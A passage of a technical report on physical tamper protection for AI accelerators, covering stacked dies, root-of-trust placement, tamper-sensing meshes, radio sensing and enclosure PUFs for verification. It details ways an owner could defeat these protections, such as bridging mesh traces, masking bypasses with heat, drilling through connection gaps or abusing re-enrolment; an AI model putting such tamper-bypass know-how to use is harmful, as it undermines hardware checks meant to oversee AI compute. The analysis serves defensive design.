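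Stacking can also make it easier for one die to spy on another. Di Natale, Rabache and colleagues (*Spying Across Chiplets*, 2026) consider a malicious chiplet with an antenna that picks up faint signals from the chiplet next to it. They simulated the supply current of a 130-nanometre circuit as it combined one byte of a key with each of the 256 possible inputs, then modelled the signal the antenna would receive. That signal was correlated with the circuit's activity. This was only a simulation and did not demonstrate an attack on a working accelerator, which would normally have no antenna inside, but it is a reason to be careful about whose chiplets go into a stack.

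### X-ray images of a closed stack

X-rays can show the structure of a stack while the dies remain bonded. The best results come from synchrotrons, large particle accelerators that produce very bright X-rays. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) cites images of 16-nanometre chips at 18.9-nanometre resolution and presents a machine-learning method that reconstructs such images up to 9.57 times faster. Commercial laboratory machines typically resolve 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre, according to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026). That is easily enough to map bonds 9 micrometres apart, but not the transistors of a modern accelerator.

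*Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (2022) calls a method "non-destructive" because the measurement can be repeated, even though preparation ruins the chip. Losing the chip hardly matters to an owner who can map one accelerator and attack another.

An X-ray image shows where the wires go but not what voltages they carry, so it can't reveal a key held in a register. Keys stored in fuses might be an exception, since a blown fuse differs physically from an intact one, but that difference would be hard to resolve inside a complete package. Imaging may be at least as useful to inspectors as to attackers, because inspectors could X-ray a sample of packages for added wires or replaced dies without taking off the lids.

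### Where the root of trust could go in an MI300

AMD's MI300 family is a good test case because it stacks logic on logic. The MI300X has eight compute dies on top of four I/O dies, which rest on a silicon interposer. TechInsights' *AMD MI300 Family Adopts 3D Packaging* says the I/O dies contain cache and system infrastructure and connect to the eight HBM stacks. Vardaman explains that the compute dies are on top so heat can pass from their backs straight to the heat sink.

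AMD does not appear to have said publicly which die holds the root of trust. The I/O dies seem more likely, given their other contents. They are also the better place for it, because an attacker would have to reach them through a compute die from above or through the interposer and substrate from below. A meter in the I/O dies could also monitor all traffic between the compute dies and the HBM. Like Petrie's guarantee chiplet, it would miss arithmetic that stays within a compute die, so some of the metering would have to remain in the exposed compute dies.

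The root of trust should sit under the middle of a compute die, where dense wiring blocks light. It should be away from gaps between dies and from filler silicon, such as the dummy dies AMD uses in V-Cache to cover the parts of the processor that the cache doesn't. These dummy dies contain no circuits, so they wouldn't block infrared light.

Even in the best spot, the root of trust could be vulnerable to an attacker who grinds away the compute die above it. A designer could respond by splitting the signing key, much as masking splits a secret:

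$$K = K_{\text{lower}} \oplus K_{\text{upper}}$$

The root of trust needs both parts of the key to sign anything, and destroying the compute die destroys $K_{\text{upper}}$. But the back of that die is exposed, so an attacker might read $K_{\text{upper}}$ optically before grinding. Splitting the key is therefore useful because it forces the attacker to succeed twice on the same unit, but it is not decisive.

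The root of trust could also keep checking that the compute die is still there, each time using different connections picked at random from thousands of bonds. An attacker would then need working contacts across a large area at a 9-micrometre pitch, instead of only having to fake signals on a few fixed connections. This looks like the best use of hybrid bonding's density for security, although nobody seems to have built it.

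### Current use in accelerators and memory

Hybrid bonding has been in volume production for years in image sensors and processors. AI accelerators that use it include AMD's MI300, MI325 and MI350 and Graphcore's Bow, a 2022 processor made by bonding whole wafers together. Rubin's compute dies sit side by side, so they don't shield one another as stacked dies do.

Press reports in mid-2026 said that HBM had not yet adopted hybrid bonding because of poor yields. The memory makers' statements support the claim that it had not been adopted. Jaesik Lee of SK hynix said at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 that the company did not expect the technique to be ready for HBM4E, which Tom's Hardware takes to mean HBM5 at the earliest. HBM4E is already well advanced. Samsung (2026) announced its first samples in May, and Evertiq's *SK hynix ships samples of 12-layer next-gen HBM4E* (2026) reported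 SK hynix's in June. Samsung has demonstrated a 16-layer stack with hybrid bonding, but its website still says only that the technique is "expected to become" important to its future packaging. Micron gave little indication of its plans at Hot Chips, according to Rißka's *HBM der Zukunft* (2026).

Lee's explanation for the delay in hybrid bonding centred on height. Thinner joints were attractive because HBM stacks could be no taller than 720 micrometres. The HBM4 standard raised the limit to 775 micrometres, which let manufacturers keep using solder, and the industry is discussing 825 to 900 micrometres for 20-layer stacks. Yield also matters, because one bad joint can ruin a whole stack. If each of 16 bonding steps worked 99% of the time, only $0.99^{16}$, or about 85%, of stacks would be good. Chiang (2026), in *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing*, reports that process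 control and cost could delay the change beyond HBM5.

The delay makes little difference to an attacker who wants to read memory traffic, because hybrid bonding within an HBM stack would bury only the connections between memory dies. The data wires from each stack to the compute die would still cross the interposer. A manufacturer has to put the memory on top of the accelerator to bury those wires. Samsung is developing such a design, called zHBM, which would also cover the back of the compute die. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung eyes zHBM products from 2029 as heat remains key hurdle* that products are not expected before 2029.

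### Stacks designed for security

In every design so far, stacking makes an attack slower and more expensive, but nothing in the stack responds to an attack. An owner who has perfected a method on other units can therefore use it without triggering an alarm.

Knechtel, Patnaik and Sinanoglu (2019), in *3D Integration*, propose a stack that could detect an attack. They would join two dies back to back, so that neither bare back faces outwards, and cover both wired sides with layers of shield wiring. A dense row of TSVs around the edge would connect the two shields into a closed cage, with circuits inside to monitor it. They argue that only 3D stacking allows a shield on all sides. Their paper presents this as a concept and reports no measurements.

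Cooling would be a serious problem for such a stack in an accelerator. The upper die's wired side would face the cold plate, so its heat would have to pass through the wiring and the shield instead of bare silicon. The design seems better suited to a small, low-power security chiplet that holds the keys. The chiplet's links to the compute dies would then be outside the cage and would need the authentication and encryption described in the previous section.

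Other researchers use stacking to hide a circuit's design. Knechtel and colleagues describe work by Yan and others on camouflaged gates, which use dummy contacts so that someone imaging the chip can't easily tell what each gate does. An earlier camouflaged gate on an ordinary chip used 5.5 times the power and four times the area of a normal one. Yan's version, for chips whose transistor layers are built one on top of another, used on average 25% more power and 43% less area than normal gates on an ordinary chip. Camouflaged gates could make a security circuit harder to find in an X-ray image, but they would not protect a key once the attacker had found the register that holds it.

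*Hardware Security for and beyond CMOS Technology* (2020), a survey that generally favours 3D designs, warns that the physical implementation of a stacked security monitor may itself become a vulnerability. For example, a monitor that relies on special connections in the die it watches is only as trustworthy as those connections. The same concern applies to the presence check suggested above for the MI300, because the compute die's maker would have to build half of it.

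## Tamper-sensing meshes in lids, substrates and underfill

A tamper-sensing mesh is a dense pattern of thin conductors across every surface that a tool could cut through. A circuit inside measures the conductors continuously, so it can raise an alarm while an attacker is still cutting, which a bonded stack of dies cannot do. Such meshes work well around the circuit boards of sealed cryptographic modules, but an accelerator package is harder to wrap because its heat leaves through the top and thousands of connections leave through the bottom.

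### Cuts, bridges and holes

The simplest mesh is one long trace whose current stops when a tool cuts it, like the copper line that Miki and colleagues buried in their test chip. An attacker can keep the current flowing by connecting two points of the trace with a wire before cutting between them. A drill may cut, nick or miss the trace, depending on the hole's size and position.

The line width $w$ and the gap $g$ determine which holes are certain to cut a line. The worst case for the defender is a hole centred on a gap, because it has to extend across the full width of a line on either side. The smallest diameter that always cuts is therefore

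$$D = g + 2w$$

With lines and gaps of 100 micrometres, $D$ is 300 micrometres. A second layer of lines that covers the gaps in the first reduces $D$ to 200 micrometres. Holes narrower than 100 micrometres can pass through a single layer without touching a line, and holes between 100 micrometres and $D$ may only nick one. A nick is very hard to measure because, in copper 15 micrometres thick, halving a line's width over a length of 200 micrometres adds only about 2 milliohms of resistance.

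### Resistance and temperature

Suppose a manufacturer covers a lid 80 millimetres square with such lines. Each line and its gap take up 200 micrometres, so the lid holds 400 lines with a total length of 32 metres. With copper's resistivity of $1.68 \times 10^{-8}$ ohm-metres, the resistance of the whole trace is

$$R = \frac{\rho L}{wt} = \frac{1.68 \times 10^{-8} \times 32}{(100 \times 10^{-6}) \times (15 \times 10^{-6})} \approx 360\ \Omega$$

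Bypassing one whole line lowers the resistance by about 0.9 ohms. But copper's resistance rises by about 0.39% per degree, so warming the lid by 50 °C raises it by about 70 ohms. Warming of less than two-thirds of a degree is enough to hide the bypass.

A real bypass could be even harder to detect, because the attacker only has to bridge the few millimetres around a hole. Bypassing 5 millimetres of one line lowers its resistance by less than 0.06 ohms, and a bridge with the same resistance as the piece it replaces leaves the line's resistance unchanged.

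Designers can cancel most of the temperature effect by comparing traces with each other. The 400 lines could form two traces, A and B, of 180 ohms each. If they are in series across a supply voltage $V$, the voltage at the point where they meet is

$$V_{\text{mid}} = V \times \frac{R_B}{R_A + R_B}$$

Heating both traces equally multiplies every resistance by the same factor, so the midpoint voltage stays the same. Bypassing one line of trace A shifts that voltage by 1.25 millivolts per volt of supply, which ordinary electronics can measure. Two such pairs side by side form a Wheatstone bridge, whose output is zero until one of the traces changes.

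The traces have to run side by side, because if each covered its own half of the lid, a temperature difference of 1.3 °C between the halves would look like a bypassed line. Trace B could also be a reference trace, buried where an attacker can't reach it without crossing the mesh. An attacker who can reach both traces might shorten them equally, so the circuit should also check the total resistance, with a wider tolerance.

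Another option is to time a pulse along the trace. *SoK*, a survey of circuit-board attacks by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, lists delay and reflections among the measurements proposed for detecting tampering. A pulse travels about 15 centimetres per nanosecond in typical board materials, so bypassing one 80-millimetre line would shorten a delay of more than 200 nanoseconds by roughly half a nanosecond. The pulse's speed depends mainly on the insulator, so it varies less with temperature than copper's resistance does. However, the resistance of a trace this long would slow and blur the pulse, so a designer would need many shorter traces.

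### Measuring capacitance

Immler, Obermaier and colleagues (2019) chose a capacitive mesh over a resistive one in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*. They argue that a resistive mesh senses only changes in its own tracks, and that an attacker can measure a track and substitute a matching resistor. A capacitive mesh also responds to nearby layers and objects.

The cover is a flexible circuit board 140 millimetres square and 243 micrometres thick. It has two layers of lines, with 16 driven electrodes in one and 16 receiving electrodes in the other. Each of the 256 pairs of driven and receiving electrodes crosses about 1,800 times. Each crossing acts as a capacitor of about 0.027 picofarads, giving each pair a total capacitance of about 50 picofarads. Grounded copper sheets on both sides screen the mesh from outside interference.

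The circuit drives two neighbouring electrodes with opposite sine waves, $V$ and $-V$, and measures the current in one receiving electrode. If the two capacitances are $C$ and $C + \Delta C$, the current at angular frequency $\omega$ is

$$I = j\omega V C - j\omega V (C + \Delta C) = -j\omega V\,\Delta C$$

The 50 picofarads cancel, leaving only the difference caused by small manufacturing irregularities, which was always below 132 femtofarads. The noise in one measurement was 1.7 femtofarads, so losing a single crossing should be clearly visible. Measuring all 128 differences takes about 38 milliseconds, or about 380 with averaging.

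Temperature is much less of a problem than it is for plain resistance. Immler and colleagues tested three covers from −20 to +60 °C. After they subtracted each electrode group's average, the remaining drift in a representative group was also below 1.7 femtofarads. The same measurements can generate a secret key, which is the subject of the next section.

A separate check tests for cuts and bridges directly. The circuit applies a voltage to one driven electrode and measures the voltage at the far end of every driven electrode. A cut electrode gives no output, while a bridge makes the voltage appear on another electrode. Neighbouring lines belong to different electrodes, so a bridge between them is hard to hide.

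### Holes in real enclosures

The best-known commercial mesh is the envelope that the materials company Gore made for IBM's cryptographic coprocessors. CircuitNet describes it as meeting Level 4, the highest level of the US government standard FIPS 140-2. Immler and colleagues report that the envelope wraps the whole module in four layers of printed lines, whose layout differs between devices, and that opaque resin surrounds it. HP's Atalla module was simpler, with two covers pressed tightly onto the board. Prying them apart released the pressure and opened electrical contacts.

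| Enclosure | Line width and spacing | Smallest hole it should always detect |
|---|---|---|
| Gore envelope, IBM 4765 | about 300 µm | about 300 µm |
| Bourns security housing | not given | 500 µm (advertised) |
| HP Atalla covers | 1 mm | 3 mm (from the formula above) |
| Immler and colleagues' cover | 100 µm | 200 µm to cut one electrode, 300 µm to cut one in each layer |

Manufacturers rarely publish the details of such enclosures or the results of attacks on them, but Immler and colleagues published both. They made 115 covers to study normal variation and drilled holes in several. For the drilling tests, they switched off the check for cut lines so that only the capacitance measurements could reveal the damage.

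A 0.3-millimetre hole near the start of a driven electrode changed 127 of the 128 differences enough to spoil the key. A similar hole near the middle changed 47. In another attack, the team made a 5-millimetre hole, held a probe over the exposed chip, and reconnected four cut electrodes with very thin copper wire, but 18 of the differences were still wrong. A repaired 0.3-millimetre hole was the hardest attack to detect, with eight differences wrong.

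The cover's other measurement, total capacitance, also changed enough to reveal the tampering in all seven attack profiles, but seven cases are too few to give a detection rate. The 5-millimetre attack was also easier than a real one, because the team opened the chip and repaired the inner electrodes before mounting the cover. Immler and colleagues lacked the tools to test one promising attack, patching a hole with a piece of another cover. They expect differences between production batches to make such a patch detectable.

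X-rays showed the mesh clearly through its copper shield. An attacker could use such an image to choose where to drill, although the team couldn't work out the capacitances from it. Gore varies the layout from one envelope to the next, which makes an image of one less useful for planning where to drill into another.

### Radio sensing

A radio sensor can monitor the space inside an enclosure instead of its walls. In *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2022), Staat, Tobisch and colleagues placed two antennas inside a metal case and measured how signals from 2 to 9 gigahertz travelled between them. The waves reflect off everything in the case, so a new object changes the received signal.

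A robot lowered metal needles through holes in the lid. In an empty aluminium box, the sensor reliably detected a needle only 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres deep. Detection was harder in a running Dell server because its fans and changing temperature also disturb the waves. The team first recorded the server's normal behaviour and ignored the 30% of frequencies that varied most. They then tested the sensor in the server for ten days, inserting a 1-millimetre needle 40 millimetres deep.

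| Equipment | Holes detected, out of 117, with no false alarms | Time per measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory network analyser | 114 to 116 (97–99%) | 250 ms |
| Commercial radio chips under $5 each | 90 to 108 (77–92%) | 700 ms |

These rates are for the part of the server that the antennas covered well. The robot could reach 170 holes, and most of those left out lay in a region where the sensor barely responded to a needle. Staat and colleagues chose the alarm threshold using the same ten days of data, so a deployed system would probably perform somewhat worse. They note that an attacker could try a plastic needle carrying a very thin wire, which they did not test.

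*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) adds a panel that can change how it reflects radio waves, so one pair of antennas can take many different measurements of the same case.

Radio sensing is poorly suited to a package. Staat and colleagues note that it may be insensitive within a quarter of a wavelength of a metal wall. At 9 gigahertz, that distance is about 8 millimetres, more than the thickness of a typical package. Reducing it to half a millimetre would require around 150 gigahertz in air. A package also has little open space for waves to travel through. The method is better suited to a larger enclosure around a board or server.

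It is hard to say whether a mesh or a radio sensor is better at detecting real attacks. Harrison and colleagues complain that researchers test nearly every tamper detector on different attacks. Drilling holes and inserting needles are two examples of such attacks. Harrison and colleagues also know of no comprehensive study of how manufacturing variation and the environment affect tamper detectors.

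### Enclosures for AI hardware

A few teams are developing enclosures specifically for AI hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) lists tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators among the proposed ways to verify AI workloads, citing Happel (2026).

The start-up TamperSec is one of the companies developing tamper-sensing enclosures. In a job advertisement on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h says that its enclosures prevent "nanometer modifications at AI chips" and that its engineers will design sensor layers and conductive traces. The advertisement includes no test results. A mesh with lines tens of micrometres wide could not detect a nanometre-scale edit directly, so the claim presumably means that the enclosure keeps ion-beam tools from reaching the chip.

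Another project, listed in PL Network's directory, is designing open, tamper-proof hardware such as GPUs that could enforce export controls or safety rules. The team says it has demonstrated prototypes at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere and has raised philanthropic seed funding, but the listing doesn't include what the prototypes detected. Petrie and Aarne mention that IBM and Private Machines already sell Level 4 modules, but these would need changes to fit an accelerator and carry away its heat. There is therefore still very little public evidence that a mesh can protect an accelerator.

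### From a box to a package

Immler and colleagues' cover sits 7.4 millimetres above the circuit board. A fine drill bit can cut only about 15 times as deep as it is wide, so an attacker would need a bit about 0.5 millimetres wide to reach the board, and a hole that size always cuts the mesh. In a package, the dies may be only 3 millimetres below the top of the lid, so a 0.2-millimetre bit could reach them. A package therefore needs a finer mesh to stop the same attack.

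However, a narrow hole is of little use for the optical attacks described earlier, because a lens gives a sharp image only if it collects light from a wide angle. Through a hole 0.2 millimetres wide and 3 millimetres deep, an attacker using infrared light at a wavelength of 1.06 micrometres could resolve details no smaller than about 20 micrometres, which is much larger than a register. Resolving 1-micrometre details would take an opening about 5 millimetres wide, which would cut about 25 lines of the example mesh. A fairly coarse mesh could therefore detect the most worrying attacks on the back of the die, provided the attacker can't repair it.

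The electrical surroundings are also much harsher. Immler and colleagues measure currents of a few nanoamperes with a 33-kilohertz signal, while an accelerator draws thousands of amperes and its load can vary at similar frequencies. Grounded shields would help, and the circuit could measure while the accelerator is idle, as with ChipletQuake. The measuring circuit should not be an obstacle. The one Immler and colleagues built used 0.6 watts, but it spread over much of a circuit board, so a package would need a version on a chip.

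### A mesh in or under the lid

A mesh in the lid covers the direct route to the backs of the compute dies and memory stacks. No power or data connection has to pass through it. The mesh needs a few contacts down to the substrate, and these can also detect when someone lifts the lid, much like the pressed contacts in HP's module.

Heat is the main obstacle. The temperature difference across a layer of thickness $t$, area $A$ and thermal conductivity $k$ is

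$$\Delta T = \frac{Q\,t}{k\,A}$$

where $Q$ is the heat flowing through it. The table below assumes that all of Rubin's 2,300 watts pass evenly through the 1,600 square millimetres above its compute dies. This overstates the heat somewhat, because the memory produces part of it. The conductivities are typical values.

| Insulating layer | Thickness | Conductivity (W/m·K) | Extra temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
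| All the plastic in Immler and colleagues' cover | 129 µm | 0.2 | about 930 °C |
| One plastic film | 12 µm | 0.2 | about 86 °C |
| Silicon dioxide | 2 µm | 1.4 | about 2 °C |
| Aluminium nitride, a ceramic | 100 µm | 170 | about 1 °C |

Plastic cannot be used above the dies. Copper lines on a thin ceramic plate or in an oxide film look feasible, although every joint between layers would add some thermal resistance. Petrie and Aarne likewise conclude, in general terms, that a boundary between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. Their alternative is to put the cooler inside the boundary, which would then no longer be the edge of the package.

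The underside of the lid is a better place for a mesh than the top because an attacker has to damage the lid before reaching it. A mesh on top would be easy to add but also easy for an attacker to study and repair. On the underside, Rubin's liquid metal would short-circuit any bare lines it touched because it conducts electricity.

The compute dies cover only about a quarter of an 80-millimetre square lid. A designer could use ceramic or oxide above the dies and memory stacks, and ordinary flexible circuit material elsewhere. The copper lines that Nagata and Miki buried in silicon could also be used above the dies, where they would add little thermal resistance. That design exists as a test chip, and plastic meshes exist as module covers, but there seems to be no published test of a mesh in the lid of a data-centre accelerator.

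### A mesh in the substrate

An attacker can also desolder the package and attack it from below. A mesh in one of the substrate's wiring layers would cover this route. Little heat leaves through the substrate, so cooling is not an obstacle. Substrate manufacturers can make lines about 10 micrometres wide, which would reduce the smallest hole that always cuts a line to 30 micrometres.

Finer lines make the electrical measurement harder. Making the lines and gaps ten times narrower requires ten times as much trace, and each metre has ten times the resistance. The 360-ohm trace in the example would become 320 metres long with a resistance of 36,000 ohms, and a single manufacturing defect anywhere along it could ruin the mesh. A designer would have to divide the mesh into many separate traces.

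The bigger problem is that the substrate's power and data connections have to pass through the mesh. A substrate 80 millimetres square with solder balls 1 millimetre apart has up to 6,400 connections. If each connection and the clearance around it take up a circle 0.6 millimetres across, the mesh is missing from about 28% of the area. An attacker can drill straight up through one of these circles without touching a mesh line. This destroys the connection, but an accelerator has thousands of power and ground connections in parallel and can probably work without one.

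Two mesh layers would help if the connections shifted sideways between them, so that lines in one layer covered the openings in the other. The circuit could also measure individual power and ground connections to detect a missing one. Both ideas would lengthen the path of the accelerator's supply current and take up wiring space. A bottom mesh is easier to build into a module's circuit board because a module needs far fewer external connections. A bottom mesh in an accelerator substrate appears to be only a proposal so far.

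### Side walls

The sides of a package are only a few millimetres high, but they give access to the gap between the lid and the substrate and to the wiring between the dies. They are in principle the easiest faces to close, because power and data pass through the bottom and almost no heat leaves through the sides.

Immler and colleagues built a vertical protection structure into the edge of their circuit board to block attacks from the side. A row of vertical conductors around the edge of the substrate, connected into a trace, could protect a package in a similar way. A substrate 80 millimetres square has a perimeter of 320 millimetres, so it would need about 1,070 conductors spaced 0.3 millimetres apart. Knechtel and colleagues proposed a 3D cage that works in much the same way at the scale of a die.

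The fence protects only the substrate. The rim of the lid above it would need its own lines, with electrical contacts through the lid adhesive. These joints are the likely weak point, because a blade that slides between two meshes cuts neither. Immler and colleagues used a secure seam where their covers meet the board but did not test it. Gore's envelope avoids most of this problem by wrapping around the whole module. A package can't be wrapped this way because of its solder balls.

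### Sensing in underfill and moulding compound

Underfill and moulding compound already fill most of the space an attacker coming in from the sides would have to cross, including the gaps between dies. If a sensor could measure the resin itself, removing any of it would raise an alarm.

Underfill touches the microbumps, so a conductive resin would short-circuit them. The resin would have to be an insulator, with a filler that raises its capacitance. Electrodes on a die or the interposer could then measure the resin around them. Researchers have built something similar on a smaller scale. Immler and colleagues describe the Coating PUF, which derives a key from a randomized material over the top of a chip. They also suggest mixing random insulating particles into a cover's base material to make repairs harder to hide.

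A sensing filler looks most practical in the moulding compound at the edges of the package, where there are few connections. Underfill surrounds tens of thousands of microbumps, including the 16,384 that carry data to and from Rubin's memory. A filler that raised the capacitance between those bumps would slow or distort signals of more than 10 gigabits per second. With the filler added, the resin would also still have to flow into gaps tens of micrometres high and protect the solder from strain.

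Heat should be less of a problem than in the lid, because the underfill is on the wired side of the dies and the moulding compound is beside them. Moisture may matter more, because resins absorb water, which changes their capacitance. Immler and colleagues' flexible covers mostly returned to their original values when dried after repeated exposure to 85% humidity at 90 °C, but this is weak evidence of how a different material would behave in a package. No one seems to have published measurements of a sensing underfill or moulding compound around an accelerator.

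## Physical unclonable functions as tamper evidence

A sensing mesh needs power to raise an alarm, and an owner can unplug an accelerator before drilling into it. A physical unclonable function (PUF) built into the enclosure needs no power during the attack, because the damage changes the key that the device derives when it next starts. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* recommends exploring such enclosures to avoid battery-backed tamper response.

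### PUFs in a chip and PUFs around it

Most PUFs sit inside a chip. An SRAM PUF, for example, uses memory cells that settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, depending on slight differences between their transistors. The resulting key identifies the die and would expose a replacement. But removing the lid or probing a nearby wire doesn't change those memory cells, so the PUF still produces the right key after someone opens the accelerator. Immler and colleagues point out that such PUFs generally can't detect, once powered on, whether someone attacked the rest of the system while it was off.

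Only a PUF in a coating or enclosure gives evidence of entry, because an intruder has to damage the material that holds the secret. *Read-Proof Hardware from Protective Coatings* (Tuyls, Schrijen and colleagues, 2006) describes an early example, made by spraying a coating full of random particles over a chip. Immler and colleagues combine the key from their cover with a secret in the chip, so that swapping either part changes the device's identity.

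### From measurement to key

The factory first measures the PUF in a step called enrolment. For a capacitive cover, this produces a list of small differences in capacitance. The device quantises each value, or assigns it to one of several numbered intervals, and records the interval numbers as a fingerprint $S$.

Later measurements will differ slightly because of noise, but a cryptographic key has to be exactly right. The device therefore picks a random codeword $C$ from an error-correcting code and stores the sum

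$$W = C + S$$

where the addition is an exclusive-or if the fingerprint consists of bits. $W$ is the helper data, and it can be public. When the device next starts, it measures a noisy fingerprint $S'$ and computes $W - S'$, which is the codeword plus any measurement errors. The code removes the errors, and subtracting the corrected codeword from $W$ gives back the original $S$. A hash of $S$ can then serve as the key.

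Suppose the fingerprint is 10110 and the code has only two words, 00000 and 11111. The device picks 11111, XORs it with the fingerprint, and stores the result, 01001, as helper data. If a later measurement gives 10010, XORing it with the helper data gives 11011. The nearest codeword is 11111, and XORing that with the helper data recovers 10110. Anyone who reads the helper data knows the fingerprint is one of two possibilities, so the five measured bits yield only a one-bit key. Practical codes are far more efficient, but they all give up some secrecy for reliability.

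Quantising needs helper data of its own. A value close to the border between two intervals could fall on the wrong side at the next measurement, so the device stores an offset that moves the value to the middle of its interval. These offsets can leak information. If the values follow a bell curve and all intervals are equally likely, the outer intervals are much wider than the central ones, so a large offset suggests that the value came from an outer interval.

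Maringer and Hiller (2025), in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, avoid this by storing only the value's relative position within its interval:

$$w = \frac{F(x) - F(q)}{p}$$

Here $F(x)$ is the proportion of values that fall below $x$, $q$ is the lower border of the interval, and $p$ is the probability that a value falls in that interval. $w$ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 whichever interval the value came from, so it doesn't reveal the interval. When the intervals are equally likely, this amounts to the method Tuyls and colleagues used in 2006.

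The finished key can decrypt firmware or sign attestation reports. Immler and colleagues use theirs to decrypt the firmware and other secrets of the enclosed system. Tuyls and colleagues use theirs as a private signing key. The factory signs the matching public key and the helper data, and the chip stores the signatures. Each time the chip starts, it checks the helper data, rebuilds the private key and confirms that this key matches the signed public key. If either check fails, the chip shuts down permanently.

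All this assumes an honest enrolment. Immler and colleagues suggest that a device could enrol again in the field if its cover ages, which is convenient for an ordinary customer. Under a treaty, an owner could exploit this by drilling the cover, repairing it roughly and enrolling the damaged version. Re-enrolment would have to require a new signature from someone the inspecting side trusts.

### Coatings and covers in tests

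Tuyls and colleagues coated chips with a hard, opaque material containing particles of titanium dioxide and titanium nitride. Sensors in the chip's top metal layer, each 120 micrometres square, measured the capacitance of the coating above them. The researchers tested 36 chips with 31 sensors each. One sensor served as a reference, and the other 30 gave three bits each, for a 90-bit fingerprint. Repeated measurements of the same chip produced fewer than four wrong bits.

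In a simulated attack, a focused ion beam made two pits 100 micrometres square. The pits were only 1.5 micrometres deep in a coating 6 micrometres thick, but 14 of the 90 bits changed, far more than the four the intended code could correct. The beam had also implanted ions in the coating, which disturbed sensors away from the pits.

An attacker who captured the damaged fingerprint would still learn a lot about the original. For a 128-bit key, which would need a fingerprint of about 174 bits, Tuyls and colleagues estimate that around $2^{51}$ candidate keys would remain. Putting their stated error rates into their formula gives closer to $2^{59}$. The owner of a large AI cluster could try every candidate in either case. At a trillion guesses per second, the search would take between about 40 minutes and a week.

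Later work moved from coating a chip to enclosing a circuit board. In 2018, Immler and others described B-TREPID, an envelope that needed a custom manufacturing process. The 2019 cover examined in the previous section uses standard flexible circuit boards instead. Both have 128 usable cells, and each cell's value is the difference between two capacitances.

The capacitance differences in the 2019 cover have a standard deviation of about 30 femtofarads, and averaging ten readings reduces the noise to about 0.5 femtofarads. After allowing for temperature, Immler and colleagues could divide the range into 40 intervals. Each cell contributes 4.18 bits of randomness on average, or 3.46 bits against an attacker who always guesses the most likely value. The true figures are probably somewhat lower because neighbouring cells are slightly correlated.

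| | Coating (2006) | Cover (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Samples measured | 36 chips | 115 covers |
| Cells | 30 | 128 |
| Fingerprint | 90 bits | about 440 bits, assuming best guesses |
| Normal errors | fewer than 4 bits | usually no more than 3 to 5 cells across the temperature range |
| Effect of damage | 14 bits wrong after two shallow pits | at least 23 cells wrong after an unrepaired 0.3 mm hole |

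There is less public evidence for other designs. *FORTRESS* is a later batteryless envelope with an embedded sensor. *Enclosure-PUF*, a talk at the 35th Chaos Communication Congress, presented a way to fingerprint a whole computer by how radio waves travel through it. The method needs no circuit to detect an attack or delete data, but radio sensing suits a server better than a package.

Adding physical irregularity to a PUF doesn't necessarily lengthen its key. *Photonic processors that carry their own unclonable fingerprint* (2026) derives keys from variations in chips that guide light through a mesh of optical components. The mesh's layout was the main limit on how much randomness reached the outputs, and routing the light differently removed that limit. This PUF is inside a chip, so it gives no evidence of entry, but enclosure PUFs could have the same problem if many of their cells respond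 to the same few variations.

Neither the coating nor the cover would transfer easily to an accelerator package. Tuyls and colleagues put their coating and sensors on the wired side of the chip, which faces the interposer in a flip-chip package, and leave protection of the back as an open question. A coating on the back would lie in the path of the heat. If it conducted heat about as well as glass, a 6-micrometre layer would make Rubin's compute dies roughly 9 °C hotter, which is tolerable. But the coating would also need sensors on the back, which is bare silicon today.

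### Reliability against sensitivity

Error correction makes a PUF usable, but it also hides damage. A standard code of 255 bits that carries a key of 131 bits can correct up to 18 errors. If each cell gives one bit and 2% of bits are wrong through ordinary noise, the device starts with about five errors. Suppose that damage turns a cell's value into a coin toss, so that half of the damaged cells come out wrong. With $d$ damaged cells, the expected number of errors is

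$$E = 0.02\,(255 - d) + 0.5\,d \approx 5.1 + 0.48\,d$$

The key fails once there are 19 errors. With 28 damaged cells, $E$ is about 18.5, so the key fails only around half the time. Damage would have to reach about 55 cells for the key to fail in 999 of 1,000 attempts.

A designer could make the PUF more sensitive by correcting fewer errors, but then more undamaged devices would fail to start.

| Errors the code corrects | Damaged cells for an even chance of failure | Undamaged start-ups that fail |
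|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 1 in about 70 |
| 14 | 20 | 1 in about 4,300 |
| 18 | 28 | 1 in about 780,000 |

Even at the failure rate in the last row, if 16,000 accelerators each started once a day, one would fail to produce its key about every seven weeks. Measuring again would normally clear the fault, so permanently shutting down after one failure, as in the design of Tuyls and colleagues, would be needlessly harsh. Maringer and Hiller want the chance of failing to produce the right key to be below one in a million, or even one in a billion.

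In the drilling tests, an unrepaired 0.3-millimetre hole destroyed at least 18% of the cover's cells. The same share of the 255-bit example would be 46 cells, and the key would almost always fail. After a careful repair, only eight of the 128 cells remained wrong, equivalent to 16 in the example, and the key would survive about 97% of the time.

Each cell in the cover has 40 possible values, so a damaged cell rarely gives the right value by chance, and the error-correcting code can be stricter. But the code must tolerate the three to five errors that temperature can cause. Immler and colleagues expect an attacker to work at the enrolment temperature, where the device makes fewer errors and the code has more capacity left to correct the damage.

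Detecting a small or repaired hole therefore requires a separate integrity check, such as the 2019 cover's tests of its lines and total capacitance. These tests can be stricter because they don't have to reproduce a secret exactly. However, a circuit decides whether the cover passes, and an attacker who can change that result can bypass the tests more easily than they could replace a missing key.

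### How much secrecy survives a hole

Making the key fail is not enough if the attacker can repair the fingerprint by calculation. The attacker usually knows where the hole is, and therefore which cells to ignore. This helps considerably, because a code that corrects 18 errors in unknown places can fill in up to 36 missing bits in known places. In general, it can cope with $e$ errors and $f$ missing bits as long as

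$$2e + f \le 36$$

With five errors from noise, the attacker could lose 26 cells and still be certain of recovering the key. An attacker who averaged many readings to remove the noise could lose all 36. In the example above, that much damage would often keep the device from starting, but an attacker with the raw measurements could still compute the key.

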